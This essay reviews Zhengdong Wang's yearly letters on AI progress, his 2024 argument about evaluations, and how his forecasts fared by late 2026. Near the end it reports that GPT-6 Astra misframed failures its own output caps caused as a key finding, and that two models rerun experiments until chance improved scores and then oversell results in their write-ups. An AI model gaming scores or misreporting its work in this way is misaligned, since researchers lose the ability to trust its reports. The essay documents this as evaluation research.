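# Zhengdong Wang's annual letters on AI progress, 2022 to 2025

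## Zhengdong Wang and his letters of 2022 and 2023

Zhengdong Wang is an AI researcher at Google DeepMind in London. Around the end of each year he posts a long letter on his personal website, mainly about AI progress over the past year. The letters for 2022 to 2025 begin just after the release of ChatGPT and come from a period in which Wang went from thinking he would not live to see machines match people across most intellectual work to expecting that he will. He described this change to the podcaster Jackson Dahl in a 2026 interview, and Dahl set out the main points in Dialectic's *AI's Reluctant Believer*.

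By the time of that interview, Wang had worked as a research engineer for about five years. Two of his known projects are agents, meaning models that take actions as well as producing text. Project Mariner, which Google presented in December 2024, operated a web browser. It interpreted the pixels, text, code and forms on the screen and carried out the user's task through a Chrome extension. Google's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* reports a score of 83.5% on WebVoyager, a set of everyday web tasks. Wang's *2024 letter* (2024) adds that the team gained 7% by letting the agent search a tree of possible actions. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), which lists Wang among its many authors, describes a later agent that acts inside virtual worlds. Wang therefore writes about systems he helps to build, and his employer gains if the public believes in them, though he labels his views as his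 own.

The letters follow the form of those by Dan Wang, who writes about China and technology. Lawfare's *ChinaTalk* introduces him as a research fellow at the Hoover History Lab who writes "beautiful annual letters", and Zhengdong Wang calls them "the whole inspiration" for his own. Marginal Revolution's *The Dan Wang year-end letter* (2020) recommends one that opens with China's technology efforts, moves on to science fiction and books about American industry, and ends with personal reflections. Zhengdong Wang's letter of 29 December 2024 has an essay on AI in place of the one on China, followed by science fiction, novels, travel, life in London and a confession about bad work habits. He writes there that the letter is the only deadline he sets himself all year.

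### Some terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text or other data.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts how a model's error falls as one of those quantities grows. In its simplest form the error is L = aC^(−b), where C is compute and researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Each further 11% cut would require another tenfold increase in compute. The curve measures prediction error and doesn't directly show which useful skills a model gains as that error falls.

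Researchers use evaluations, or evals, which are scored tests, to compare models and decide what to try next. In a typical task from one eval, WebVoyager, the agent has to find a recipe for baked salmon that takes under half an hour and has at least four stars.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The term has no agreed definition, and Wang made a claim about this in his 2023 letter.

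### The 2022 letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, described how companies were cutting research on voice assistants, which they had come to see as failures, even as the New York Post asked whether ChatGPT could eliminate Google within two years and The Atlantic declared the college essay dead.

Wang referred back to his 2022 letter twice in the *2024 letter*, both times about fiction. In the 2022 letter, he had praised the cartoon *Star Trek: Lower Decks* for its lack of cynicism and disliked Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, in which a few very clever people predict the course of history.

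The second of these has some bearing on AI, at least as he developed it later. In 2024 he contrasted Asimov with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought it grotesque to claim an infallible scientific key to history. Wang remarked that people were now trying again to find one, with more data and more compute. He had a related complaint about stories and arguments in which an AI is so clever that no human plan can succeed against it, and gave superhuman persuasion as an example. He found the argument hard to oppose because, as with an appeal to God, one can always reply that the machine will have thought of something better. He allowed that it might turn out to be right.

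That is a temperament more than a forecast, and events cannot really score it. They can score what he published the following summer.

### Wang's doubts in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that over a thousand technologists and AI experts signed an open letter the same month asking for a six-month halt to advanced AI development. Meanwhile, Google merged its research team into DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, to move faster towards AGI.

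In June, Wang and Arjun Ramani, a correspondent at The Economist, published their reasons for doubt in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. They measured "transformative" by economic growth. Trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded three percent a year, even with the arrival of steam, electricity and the internet. Ramani and Wang did not rule out that AI would break this pattern, but they wanted strong evidence before expecting it.

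Ramani and Wang's main argument concerns bottlenecks, an idea they took from the economist William Baumol. They suggested that in an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, an AI that made writing 100 times faster but didn't speed up construction might only double the size of the economy. For example, if people want the two goods in fixed proportion and half of all labour goes to each, the labour needed for one unit of both falls from 1 to 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.505, about 1.98. They applied the same reasoning to invention. If a scientist must both summarise papers and pipette fluids into test tubes, the pipetting still limits the pace of the work even when an AI summarises instantly.

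They then listed the steps that looked hard to improve. Robots lagged far behind language models. Ten times more compute would need hundreds of billions of dollars of extra hardware, which SemiAnalysis had called impractical. High-quality text might run out by 2026. Much human skill is tacit, so nobody has written it down for a model to learn from. Society could also refuse to adopt technology that already existed. Drivers on the London Underground, for example, earned close to twice the national median, although the means to replace them, wholly or partly, had existed for decades. They also answered the objection that AI would soon automate AI research and then clear the other hurdles by itself, arguing that many of the same hurdles stood in the way of automating research.

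The essay's technical argument has aged badly, as Wang soon acknowledged. In the *2024 letter* he called reports of a fatal data shortage greatly exaggerated. The essay had also quoted, with approval, a verdict that the field had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers, but eighteen months later he cited autonomous vehicles as a success. Ramani and Wang did better in noticing that OpenAI was in no hurry to train GPT-5 and suspecting that human tinkering had begun to look more attractive than sheer scale. By Wang's account, models did not seem to get much bigger in 2024. They still improved a great deal, because OpenAI's o1 and o3 used more compute to work out each answer.

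The economic part is harder to judge, since three years are too few to establish a trend in growth. But it depends partly on the technical part. In the fixed-proportions case, if a share s of labour goes to tasks that AI cannot speed up, improvements elsewhere can raise output by at most a factor of 1/s. That limit is 2 if s is a half and 20 if s is a twentieth. The Gradient essay gives no estimate of s, which has been falling as AI overcomes technical hurdles. The bottleneck argument is still valid, but it supports the sceptics less as s falls.

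Ramani and Wang also argued that an uncontrollable AI would have to clear the same hurdles as an economic transformation, so they thought nearer harms, such as bias and misuse, were more pressing. Wang has stayed close to that position. He told Dialectic in 2026 that he worried more about malicious people than about machines escaping control, and that he saw a larger risk in the loss of individual liberty, for which his remedy was plenty of competition. But because he now expects AGI within his lifetime, he can no longer cite those hurdles as a reason to worry less about uncontrollable AI.

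### AGI before a definition of AGI

In the Gradient essay, Ramani and Wang gave reasons for doubt, including that researchers "still struggle to concretely specify" what they are trying to build. They quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who had complained a decade earlier that "AGI" was coming to mean a smarter sort of chatbot.

In November 2023, researchers at Wang's company tried to clarify what "AGI" means. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, defined the term by what a system can do. Jack Clark (2023), in *Import AI 348*, an issue of his AI newsletter, welcomed the result as finally "falsifiable and useful".

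Wang's letter at the end of that year drew a different conclusion from the same premise as in June, that AGI had no agreed definition. The missing definition had been a reason to expect slow progress, but Wang now wrote that he could increasingly imagine researchers building "a machine that people agree is AGI" before anyone found words that people agreed defined it.

People can agree that a machine is AGI without agreeing on a definition, as long as the machine meets the standard each of them already holds. Those standards differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in a survey of definitions on the blog of the virtual-reality brand VIVE, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The roboticist Murray Shanahan looks for the ability to learn a wide range of tasks as people do. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, cares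 about how efficiently a system learns, since enough training can produce skill without much generality. Early in 2025 Hassabis wanted consistency, and complained that models strong in some areas were still surprisingly weak in others.

So agreement should come late, when a system meets the most demanding standard in wide use. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 fit this fairly well. The same system can already look like AGI if judged by the useful work it does, but not if judged by how efficiently it learns. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports on researchers who think that true intelligence may need a different design, such as models that represent the physical world. There is still no general agreement that any machine is AGI, and in 2026 Wang still spoke of AGI as something to come.

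There is still no agreed definition of AGI either, and published tests have not supplied one. In June 2024 Chollet presented ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as the only benchmark that measured progress towards general intelligence. According to Wang's *2024 letter*, when o3 passed the human level on it that December, people who had dismissed the test as narrow began to admire it, and Chollet had to remind everyone that he had never said passing it implied AGI. Lawyers have also had trouble defining AGI. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft included terms that depended on its arrival, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. A panel can reach a verdict before everyone accepts a definition, which is roughly the order Wang had in mind.

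Still, his claim is about which of two things happens first, and so far neither has. He looks right that people won't settle on a definition first, but it is more doubtful that they will agree about a machine. The best reason for doubt comes from his interview with Dialectic, where he calls the search for a definition "possibly hopeless" because people have written books about distinctions for thousands of years without settling them. According to the notes, machines will also keep passing goalposts while people keep moving them. If that never stops, people will not agree about the machine any more than about the words. The 2023 claim can come true only if people stop moving the goalposts, either because a system becomes so capable that nobody can think of a serious exception or because they lose interest in the question. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the rival meanings of the term,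 quotes a friend of its author who is sure that "we'll know AGI when we see it", as with obscenity, but the author is not reassured, given how long people have argued about obscenity.

The lack of a definition also makes Wang's expectation of AGI within his lifetime hard to judge. He seems to have reached that expectation by recognition, too. Over five years, he kept devising his own tests from problems he knew well enough to notice if a model cheated, made predictions, and found that the models' results contradicted them.

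## The 2024 letter: models will pass any test that can be stated

Wang opened the essay in his *2024 letter* by asking what it means to give a model a capability. That year, AI companies had advertised their models' abilities more than their size. The new models could read very long inputs, handle text, images and audio together, reason through hard problems and operate a computer. In September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. In October Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of a "compressed 21st century" and predicted that powerful AI, once it existed, would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten (passage reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*).

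Wang was most interested in people who liked AI, had not expected it to move so fast in 2024, and still did not believe Altman and Amodei. He named the mathematician Terence Tao and the economist Matt Clancy. Tao tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* quotes his verdict that it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and reports that his view was much warmer in 2026. Clancy had set out his doubts a year earlier in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Even if an AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy gave only a 10% to 20% chance of economic growth reaching ten times its usual rate for a decade. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", and he didn't trust economic models to forecast that far outside historical experience.

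Wang thought that the two sides agreed on more than they seemed to. Altman and Tao both accept that AI can solve hard mathematics problems, and both think an AI that could reason generally would be very useful in research. They disagree about how strongly solving those problems indicates general reasoning. Amodei and Clancy agree that AI will soon act in the real world, but disagree on whether economists should therefore count it as labour, like people, in their growth models. Clancy had read Amodei's essay and doubted that more discussion would change either man's mind much, since people rely on intuition when their theories can't settle a question.

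Wang therefore proposed talking about evaluations instead of capabilities. People who disagree about whether a model reasons can still easily agree on its exam score.

### Why researchers use imperfect tests

To show where the scores come from, Wang invented a young researcher who visits DeepMind's London office to work on the web-browsing agent Mariner. The researcher wants to know whether to train a model on Wikipedia articles, Reddit comments or a mixture. He could judge a chess program by counting its wins, but it is much less clear what "better" means for a language model, and finding out from users takes a long time. He needs a number by morning to decide what to try next.

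His first idea is to release the model repeatedly as it trains and judge it by the company's stock price. His boss prefers the SAT, the American college admissions exam, because it is quick to mark and supposed to measure intelligence. The Wikipedia model gets a perfect score, so the researcher releases it. It flops because it is boring, while the public would have loved the Reddit model.

The stock price is close to what some people at the company want, but nobody could use it to guide daily research. The SAT is practical, but in this case it picks the wrong model. Wang argues that real evaluations resemble the SAT. They have to be legible, meaning quantitative and public, so that everyone can compare results, and they have to be fast. These requirements make them imperfect, because much of what people want from a general-purpose model is hard to put into a number and takes time to show.

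The choice of test determines what researchers work on. In *Successful language model evals*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls evals "incentives for the research community" and argues that a key job of a team's leader is to dictate which one to optimise. Wang went further, suggesting that AI researchers only do research when they choose the evaluation, and that the rest of the time "they're just optimizing a number". He still held this view in 2026, when he told Dialectic that even a self-improving AI would only postpone the question of what makes a good eval.

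### What is in the tests

Wang suspected that most people who discuss these tests have never read them, so he quoted some of the questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One question is which of four meals with equal calories needs the most land to produce. Another is how many times a medic should try to insert a cannula before handing over to a senior colleague. Leading models were answering roughly 80% to 90% of MMLU questions correctly by the end of 2024.

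For reasoning, OpenAI reported scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. One problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) satisfy two conditions:

a + b + c = 300

a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000

These combine into (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100 and the other two must add up to 200. Each of the three positions for the 100 allows 201 triples, which makes 603, but that counts (100, 100, 100) three times, so the answer is 601. Finding the factorisation takes some ingenuity, but marking an answer only requires comparing it with 601, so the problem suits a researcher who needs a score quickly.

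The web tasks in WebVoyager are more mundane. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel room in Jakarta for two people for three nights.

Wang found it hard to imagine anyone who understood language failing MMLU, or a world-class reasoner failing AIME. But he wouldn't infer that a model understood language or could reason just because it passed. He thought researchers often blur this distinction in practice. A team that uses MMLU to make decisions every day is treating it as a nearly sufficient definition of language understanding, usually without defending that definition. Outsiders then assume the experts had good reasons for choosing it.

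The risk is overfitting to the evaluation. Ordinarily, a model overfits when it fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new tasks. Researchers overfit to an evaluation when they keep raising the score without improving what the score is supposed to represent. Willison (2025) quotes a check for this from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. If a skilled human judge finds system A much better than system B, the evaluation should give A a much higher score, and if the judge finds them similar, their scores should be similar. When two systems break this rule, as the Wikipedia and Reddit models do, Ng would change the evaluation.

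Wang also thought that researchers could fix a test by adding whatever its critics said was missing. Researchers are slower to drop an old test. He noted that every model the major labs had released so far, even o1, improved on MMLU, although he considered MMLU a terrible test of reasoning. A lab that published a lower score for a good reason would still have to explain it to people who saw only the drop.

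Two imaginary pundits then argue about o3, o1's successor, which had nearly aced AIME. One admits he is surprised and decides that AIME must have been a narrower test than he thought, as chess was. He points out that some models can solve hard mathematics problems but get wrong whether 9.11 is less than 9.9. The other pundit, who has been winning money on prediction markets, thinks AIME is a good enough signal. She says researchers can add the question about decimals, and the next model will get that right too. She expects people will soon use models for problems they care about, and then nobody will need to settle what intelligence is.

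Wang did not side with either pundit. He wanted them to start from a point they both accepted, that "the model does the eval". The phrase adapts a line from *Moneyball*, a film about a baseball team that hires unfashionable players because they get on base. Mariner fit the phrase because it had scored well on WebVoyager. But when Josh Woodward of Google Labs discussed it in Sequoia Capital's *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications*, he called an AI that operates a computer "a huge new capability" and said it was accurate "sometimes", so either pundit could have quoted him.

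### Why Wang expected models to pass

Wang's first conclusion was that "we will achieve every evaluation we can state". He used "evaluation" to mean a test that is legible, fast, and either useful in itself or a good approximation of something people want. He included very ambitious tests, such as proving unproven theorems, isolating biological effects with high accuracy and building dexterous robots.

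Wang argued in part that more and more problems have a form that suits AI. Demis Hassabis had listed three properties that make a problem suitable: a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an efficient simulator. The board game Go has all three, since a program can play itself any number of times and the winner is always clear. Wang thought human ingenuity could make many other problems fit this description. Language is a search through strings drawn from a finite vocabulary, and one can treat logical steps or physical actions the same way. Where data is short, people will pay for more. Finding a clear objective is the hard part, but researchers can agree that a test is useful without agreeing on what passing it means.

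He also argued that the methods were nothing special. Researchers had long known that ever-larger pre-training would become too expensive, and that test-time compute, the compute a model spends while working on an answer, might take over. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a plot in which accuracy rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of test-time compute, so if going from one unit of compute to ten added 15 points, going from ten to a hundred would add about another 15. Wang imagined a team that began with this plot as its target and worked until its results matched it. He quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that one thing they tried was simply having the model "think for longer".

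Amodei had described Anthropic's computer-using agent in much the same way. Claude could already analyse images, so Anthropic trained it to respond to a screenshot with a place to click or a key to press, then ran these steps in a loop. Amodei said this took little additional training. Wang concluded that any sensible recipe will work if strong researchers have a clear number to improve.

Both examples support his claim, but he chose them after they had succeeded. He didn't discuss any test that researchers had worked on for years without success.

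Moore's law fits Wang's argument less neatly than he allowed. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling about every two years. Wang treated this prediction as an evaluation that engineers then worked to meet, and he saw AI scaling laws the same way. By Wang's account, pre-training would already have stalled if DeepMind's Chinchilla work had not corrected a mistake in how earlier researchers set up their training runs. He also quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis on how chipmakers kept computing power growing after processor clock speeds stopped rising, by putting several cores on each chip. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, views the same history more critically. He remarks that people reinterpreted Moore's law "to ensure its survival" and are now doing the same with scaling laws.

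Clock speed was a legible and fast measure that engineers badly wanted to raise. When they couldn't, they made progress on something else. That history supports the claim that researchers who get stuck on one measure tend to find another they can improve, but not the claim that they will achieve every measure they can state.

### Why Wang expected models to fall short

Wang's second conclusion was that "we will fall short on every capability we struggle to state". He used AI research as an example. RE-Bench is a set of research tasks, such as speeding up low-level code or running a study of scaling laws. Wang expected models to master it, because researchers know in some detail how to do such a study. But they can't write down how Jared Kaplan and colleagues first thought of looking for scaling laws in AI.

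He noticed a similar pattern in o1's exam results. The model was far better than its predecessor at mathematics, code and the hard sciences, but scored about the same in AP English, an exam for American high-school students. Wang did not think this showed the humanities lacked rigour. People believe some novels are better than others, yet they struggle to define what makes one a classic.

Wang bases this on an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices draw on knowledge scattered among many people, which no planner could collect. Buyers and sellers discover a price by trading. Similarly, nobody knows whether a new novel will become a classic until people have been reading it for some time. People may not know what they want until they see it, and seeing it may change what they want. So some tests are difficult to write, and they also have no correct mark yet when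 the model gives its answer.

Justice presents a different problem because people, Wang wrote, have plenty of definitions of it but don't trust one another's. Some recent attempts to test AI on statecraft have this problem. *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, from ChinaTalk, describes PresidentBench, a test devised by ChinaTalk's host. A Chinese model's answers were nonchalant about an invasion of Taiwan, while Claude's favored keeping the island free and independent. An examiner can easily record that difference, but has to take a side to mark either answer correct.

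### The objection from chess

Machines came to play chess well without the general intelligence that researchers once thought they would need. Perhaps each new success only shows that another test was narrow.

People who build tests for a living take this seriously. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski discusses GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions that a web search won't answer. In 2020, he would have expected an AI that could answer such questions to have much bigger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time models got half of them right. He suspects that this gap will keep appearing, because real work is so hard to capture in a test. His colleague Greg Burnham is more cheerful, mainly because he infers less from a score. He expects a model that does well on GPQA to do well on similar questions, and leaves it to others to work out how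 much that helps a scientist.

Wang has the optimistic pundit give his reply. She says that chess was not a dead end, since researchers learned from it and won support for harder problems. She adds that they can turn any gap a critic finds into a new question, and that eventually they can test models on problems people want solved instead of on substitutes.

Her last point is the best one. If the test is to prove an open theorem and the model proves it, it doesn't matter whether the test was narrow. Burnham says much the same about Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems, each of which some mathematician cares about for its own sake. The same is nearly true of software with an exact specification. In another Epoch AI test, models had to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. They rebuilt one whose original had about 16,000 lines, a job Adamczewski guessed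 would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

The reply about adding questions is weaker. It works if there are a limited number of gaps, or if training a model to close some also closes others. Otherwise researchers would have to write down every part of a job, including the parts that Wang says nobody can state. The two pundits' underlying disagreement is about how far models generalise, and Wang offered no way to find out. Burnham suggests keeping hidden tests of unrelated kinds of work, such as office administration and video games, and seeing whether scores on them rise together. He concedes that a lab might happen to have trained on something similar. In 2026 Wang himself came fairly close to his doubtful pundit's view when he told Dialectic that automating the tasks in a job doesn't automate the job, because the work moves to whatever nobody has specified.

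Some goals also fall between his two conclusions, because people can state them exactly but can't check them quickly. One example is developing a drug that adds ten years to patients' lives. Wang wrote that cheap compute had made all evaluations faster, but it does little to speed up a trial that has to wait for people to age. Clancy noted in the 2023 debate that medical research has to wait for diseases to progress. Besiroglu answered that researchers could run many experiments at once and replace some with simulations. They did not settle the matter, and much of what Amodei promised in medicine depends on it.

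The word "state" also makes Wang's two conclusions hard to disprove. If models kept failing some test, a defender of Wang could say that nobody had stated it properly. If an AI wrote a classic novel, the defender could say that people must have learned how to state what a classic is. The conclusions can be tested only when Wang says in advance whether something can be stated, as he did in several places.

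### The forecasts

These are the predictions in the *2024 letter*:

- Researchers will "almost surely" achieve the measurable breakthroughs that Altman and Amodei named, including proofs of unproven theorems, highly accurate isolation of biological effects and dexterous robots, "very soon". Wang added, half seriously: "Why not overcorrect and predict that we'll achieve them all in 2025?"
- Demand for automating actions will pay for simulated environments in which to test agents safely.
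- Models will "saturate RE-Bench soon", meaning that they will score so high that it no longer separates them. Wang looked forward to starting a scaling study with a single prompt.
- There will be "much confusion" about whether models are automating research or only speeding up a researcher's rote tasks.
- AI will not produce classic writing "as we agree on it", although it will do very well at each separate step that goes into such writing.
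- Models will "surely" pass the most ambitious tests then being proposed in social science, such as generating and testing hypotheses in simulation, but the Hayekian obstacle will hold back progress.
- Amodei will not see AI improve the legal system by "making broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way".
- No oracle will solve the problems that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised that December, and no machine will give a more satisfying answer than "42", the useless reply of the great computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

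## How the 2024 forecasts have held up

Wang posted the *2024 letter* on 29 December 2024. By early December 2026, a little over 23 months later, his prediction about mathematics had come true. His predictions of failure also look right so far, though most had no deadline. Two of the breakthroughs he was surest of, in biology and robotics, are hard to score because he did not say what would count as a breakthrough.

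| Forecast | How firmly Wang put it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves unproven theorems | "Almost surely", "very soon" | Right |
| AI isolates biological effects very accurately | "Almost surely", "very soon" | Too vague to score |
| AI controls dexterous robots | "Almost surely", "very soon" | Too vague to score |
| All of these arrive in 2025 | A playful question | Not a forecast |
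| Models saturate RE-Bench | Firm, "soon" | Probably right about matching experts |
| Demand pays for simulated environments where agents can act safely | Firm, no date | Right about the environments, wrong about safety |
| People are confused about whether AI automates research | Firm, no date | Right, but an easy call |
| Models pass ambitious tests in social science | "Surely", no date | Open, though one was close in 2024 |
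| AI falls short of classic writing | Firm, no date | Right so far, but too early to fail |
| Amodei never sees AI make the law more impartial | Firm, within his lifetime | Right so far |
| No machine gives a better answer than "42" | Playful | Impossible to score |

### Theorems and other stated tests

In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Mathematicians extend the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, every s at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. Many results about prime numbers depend on it.

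On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the result. An invariant subspace is a part of a space that a linear operator maps into itself. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every linear operator has one besides the zero vector and the whole space. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also has such a subspace that is closed. Claude's paper constructs an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

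Both results came in under two years, which is "very soon" for problems this old. Neither came in 2025, but Wang had only asked whether he should overcorrect by predicting that they would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

These successes fit Wang's conclusion better than his explanation. He thought researchers succeed by choosing a number and raising it, but an open theorem has no such number, because an incomplete proof scores nothing. A lab therefore has to improve its model on problems with known answers and hope the skill carries over. Wang's two pundits disagreed about whether it would. The mathematical results of 2026 support the optimistic one, who expected people to move on from tests and use models directly on problems they wanted solved.

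Models have also kept passing the tests that have numerical scores. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the Chollet puzzles that o3 passed in 2024. The *2024 letter* also quoted tasks from OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, such as finding a lost file and copying its location. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers write harder tests as models pass the old ones, so there will nearly always be a test that models haven't passed, and that alone doesn't count against Wang.

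A proof is also a less convenient test than it looks unless a computer can check it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a batch of mathematical results, produced by an internal model, that OpenAI released on 6 October. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The best remedy is a formal version that a computer can check, which OpenAI had supplied for many of the proofs.

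### Biology and robots

Wang counted the "highly accurate isolation of biological effects" and "dexterous robotic embodiments" among the goals that people can state, but he didn't specify a test for either. A biological test might require a model to predict how much switching off each of a thousand genes changes the level of a given protein, with the predictions then compared with new laboratory measurements. A test for robots might list fifty household jobs, an unfamiliar kitchen and a required success rate. Without such tests, people can pick out successes or failures to support either view of whether the goals have been met.

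Robots may well be the harder of the two. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, said the newest Claude model was "almost" AGI, but only after limiting the question to intellectual tasks on a computer and explicitly leaving out the physical world (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). That is weak evidence about robots, but it suggests that even someone impressed by AI doesn't yet judge it by how well it does physical tasks.

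### RE-Bench

The RE-Bench forecast is a much better one to score because Wang named the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench in November 2024. The test has seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering. In one, the contestant uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. METR gave the starting code a score of 0 and its own strong solution a 1, so a very good attempt can score above 1.

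METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts, who improved on the starting code in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat METR's solution in 24%. With two hours in total for each task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents quickly found early improvements but made poor use of extra time, so Wang was in effect predicting that they would soon learn to use it.

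The best recent evidence comes from related tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists "open-ended optimization of defined metrics" among the things AI can already do, which fairly describes most of RE-Bench. One of RE-Bench's seven tasks is to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar task. METR gave each participant eight hours of active working time and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

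So this kind of task still separates a newer model from an older one, at least when a person works with the model. If "saturate" means that models can no longer be distinguished by their scores, the forecast may not have come true yet, and on tasks with no maximum score it could take a long time. If it means that agents match the human experts, Wang is very probably right.

### Is AI automating research?

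Wang also expected "much confusion" about whether models were automating research or only speeding it up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has some of the most detailed figures from inside a lab. OpenAI grouped the jobs its researchers gave to agents by how long each would take a person, and estimated how often the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for jobs of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for jobs of four to eight hours. It also reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

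OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. If there were only those two kinds of job, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the total to three fifths, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to 57% without the agents getting any better.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best ones. That doesn't settle Wang's question, since a team might also give up a few colleagues to keep its computers. The interviews are more informative. According to The Rundown AI, researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.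 One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, notes that agents rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful jobs of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

Other organisations use different measures. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The available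 measures of how far AI has automated research therefore include a success rate, a share of the work and a speed-up. Wang was right that there would be confusion, though some was to be expected.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models against the standard it applies to its own staff. In an October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

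Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. But Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and that job is now partly automated.

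A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, Epoch found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Epoch marked the work by hand, giving GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This gap supports Wang's warning that a score can miss much of what people want from a model.

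Owen and Bye describe a test that bears more directly on his second conclusion, that AI will fall short wherever people struggle to state what they want. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (hours on one AI chip) and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable achieved none. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both oversold the results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably read the human paper in training still didn't match its method, so the models had trouble carrying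 out ideas as well as coming up with them.

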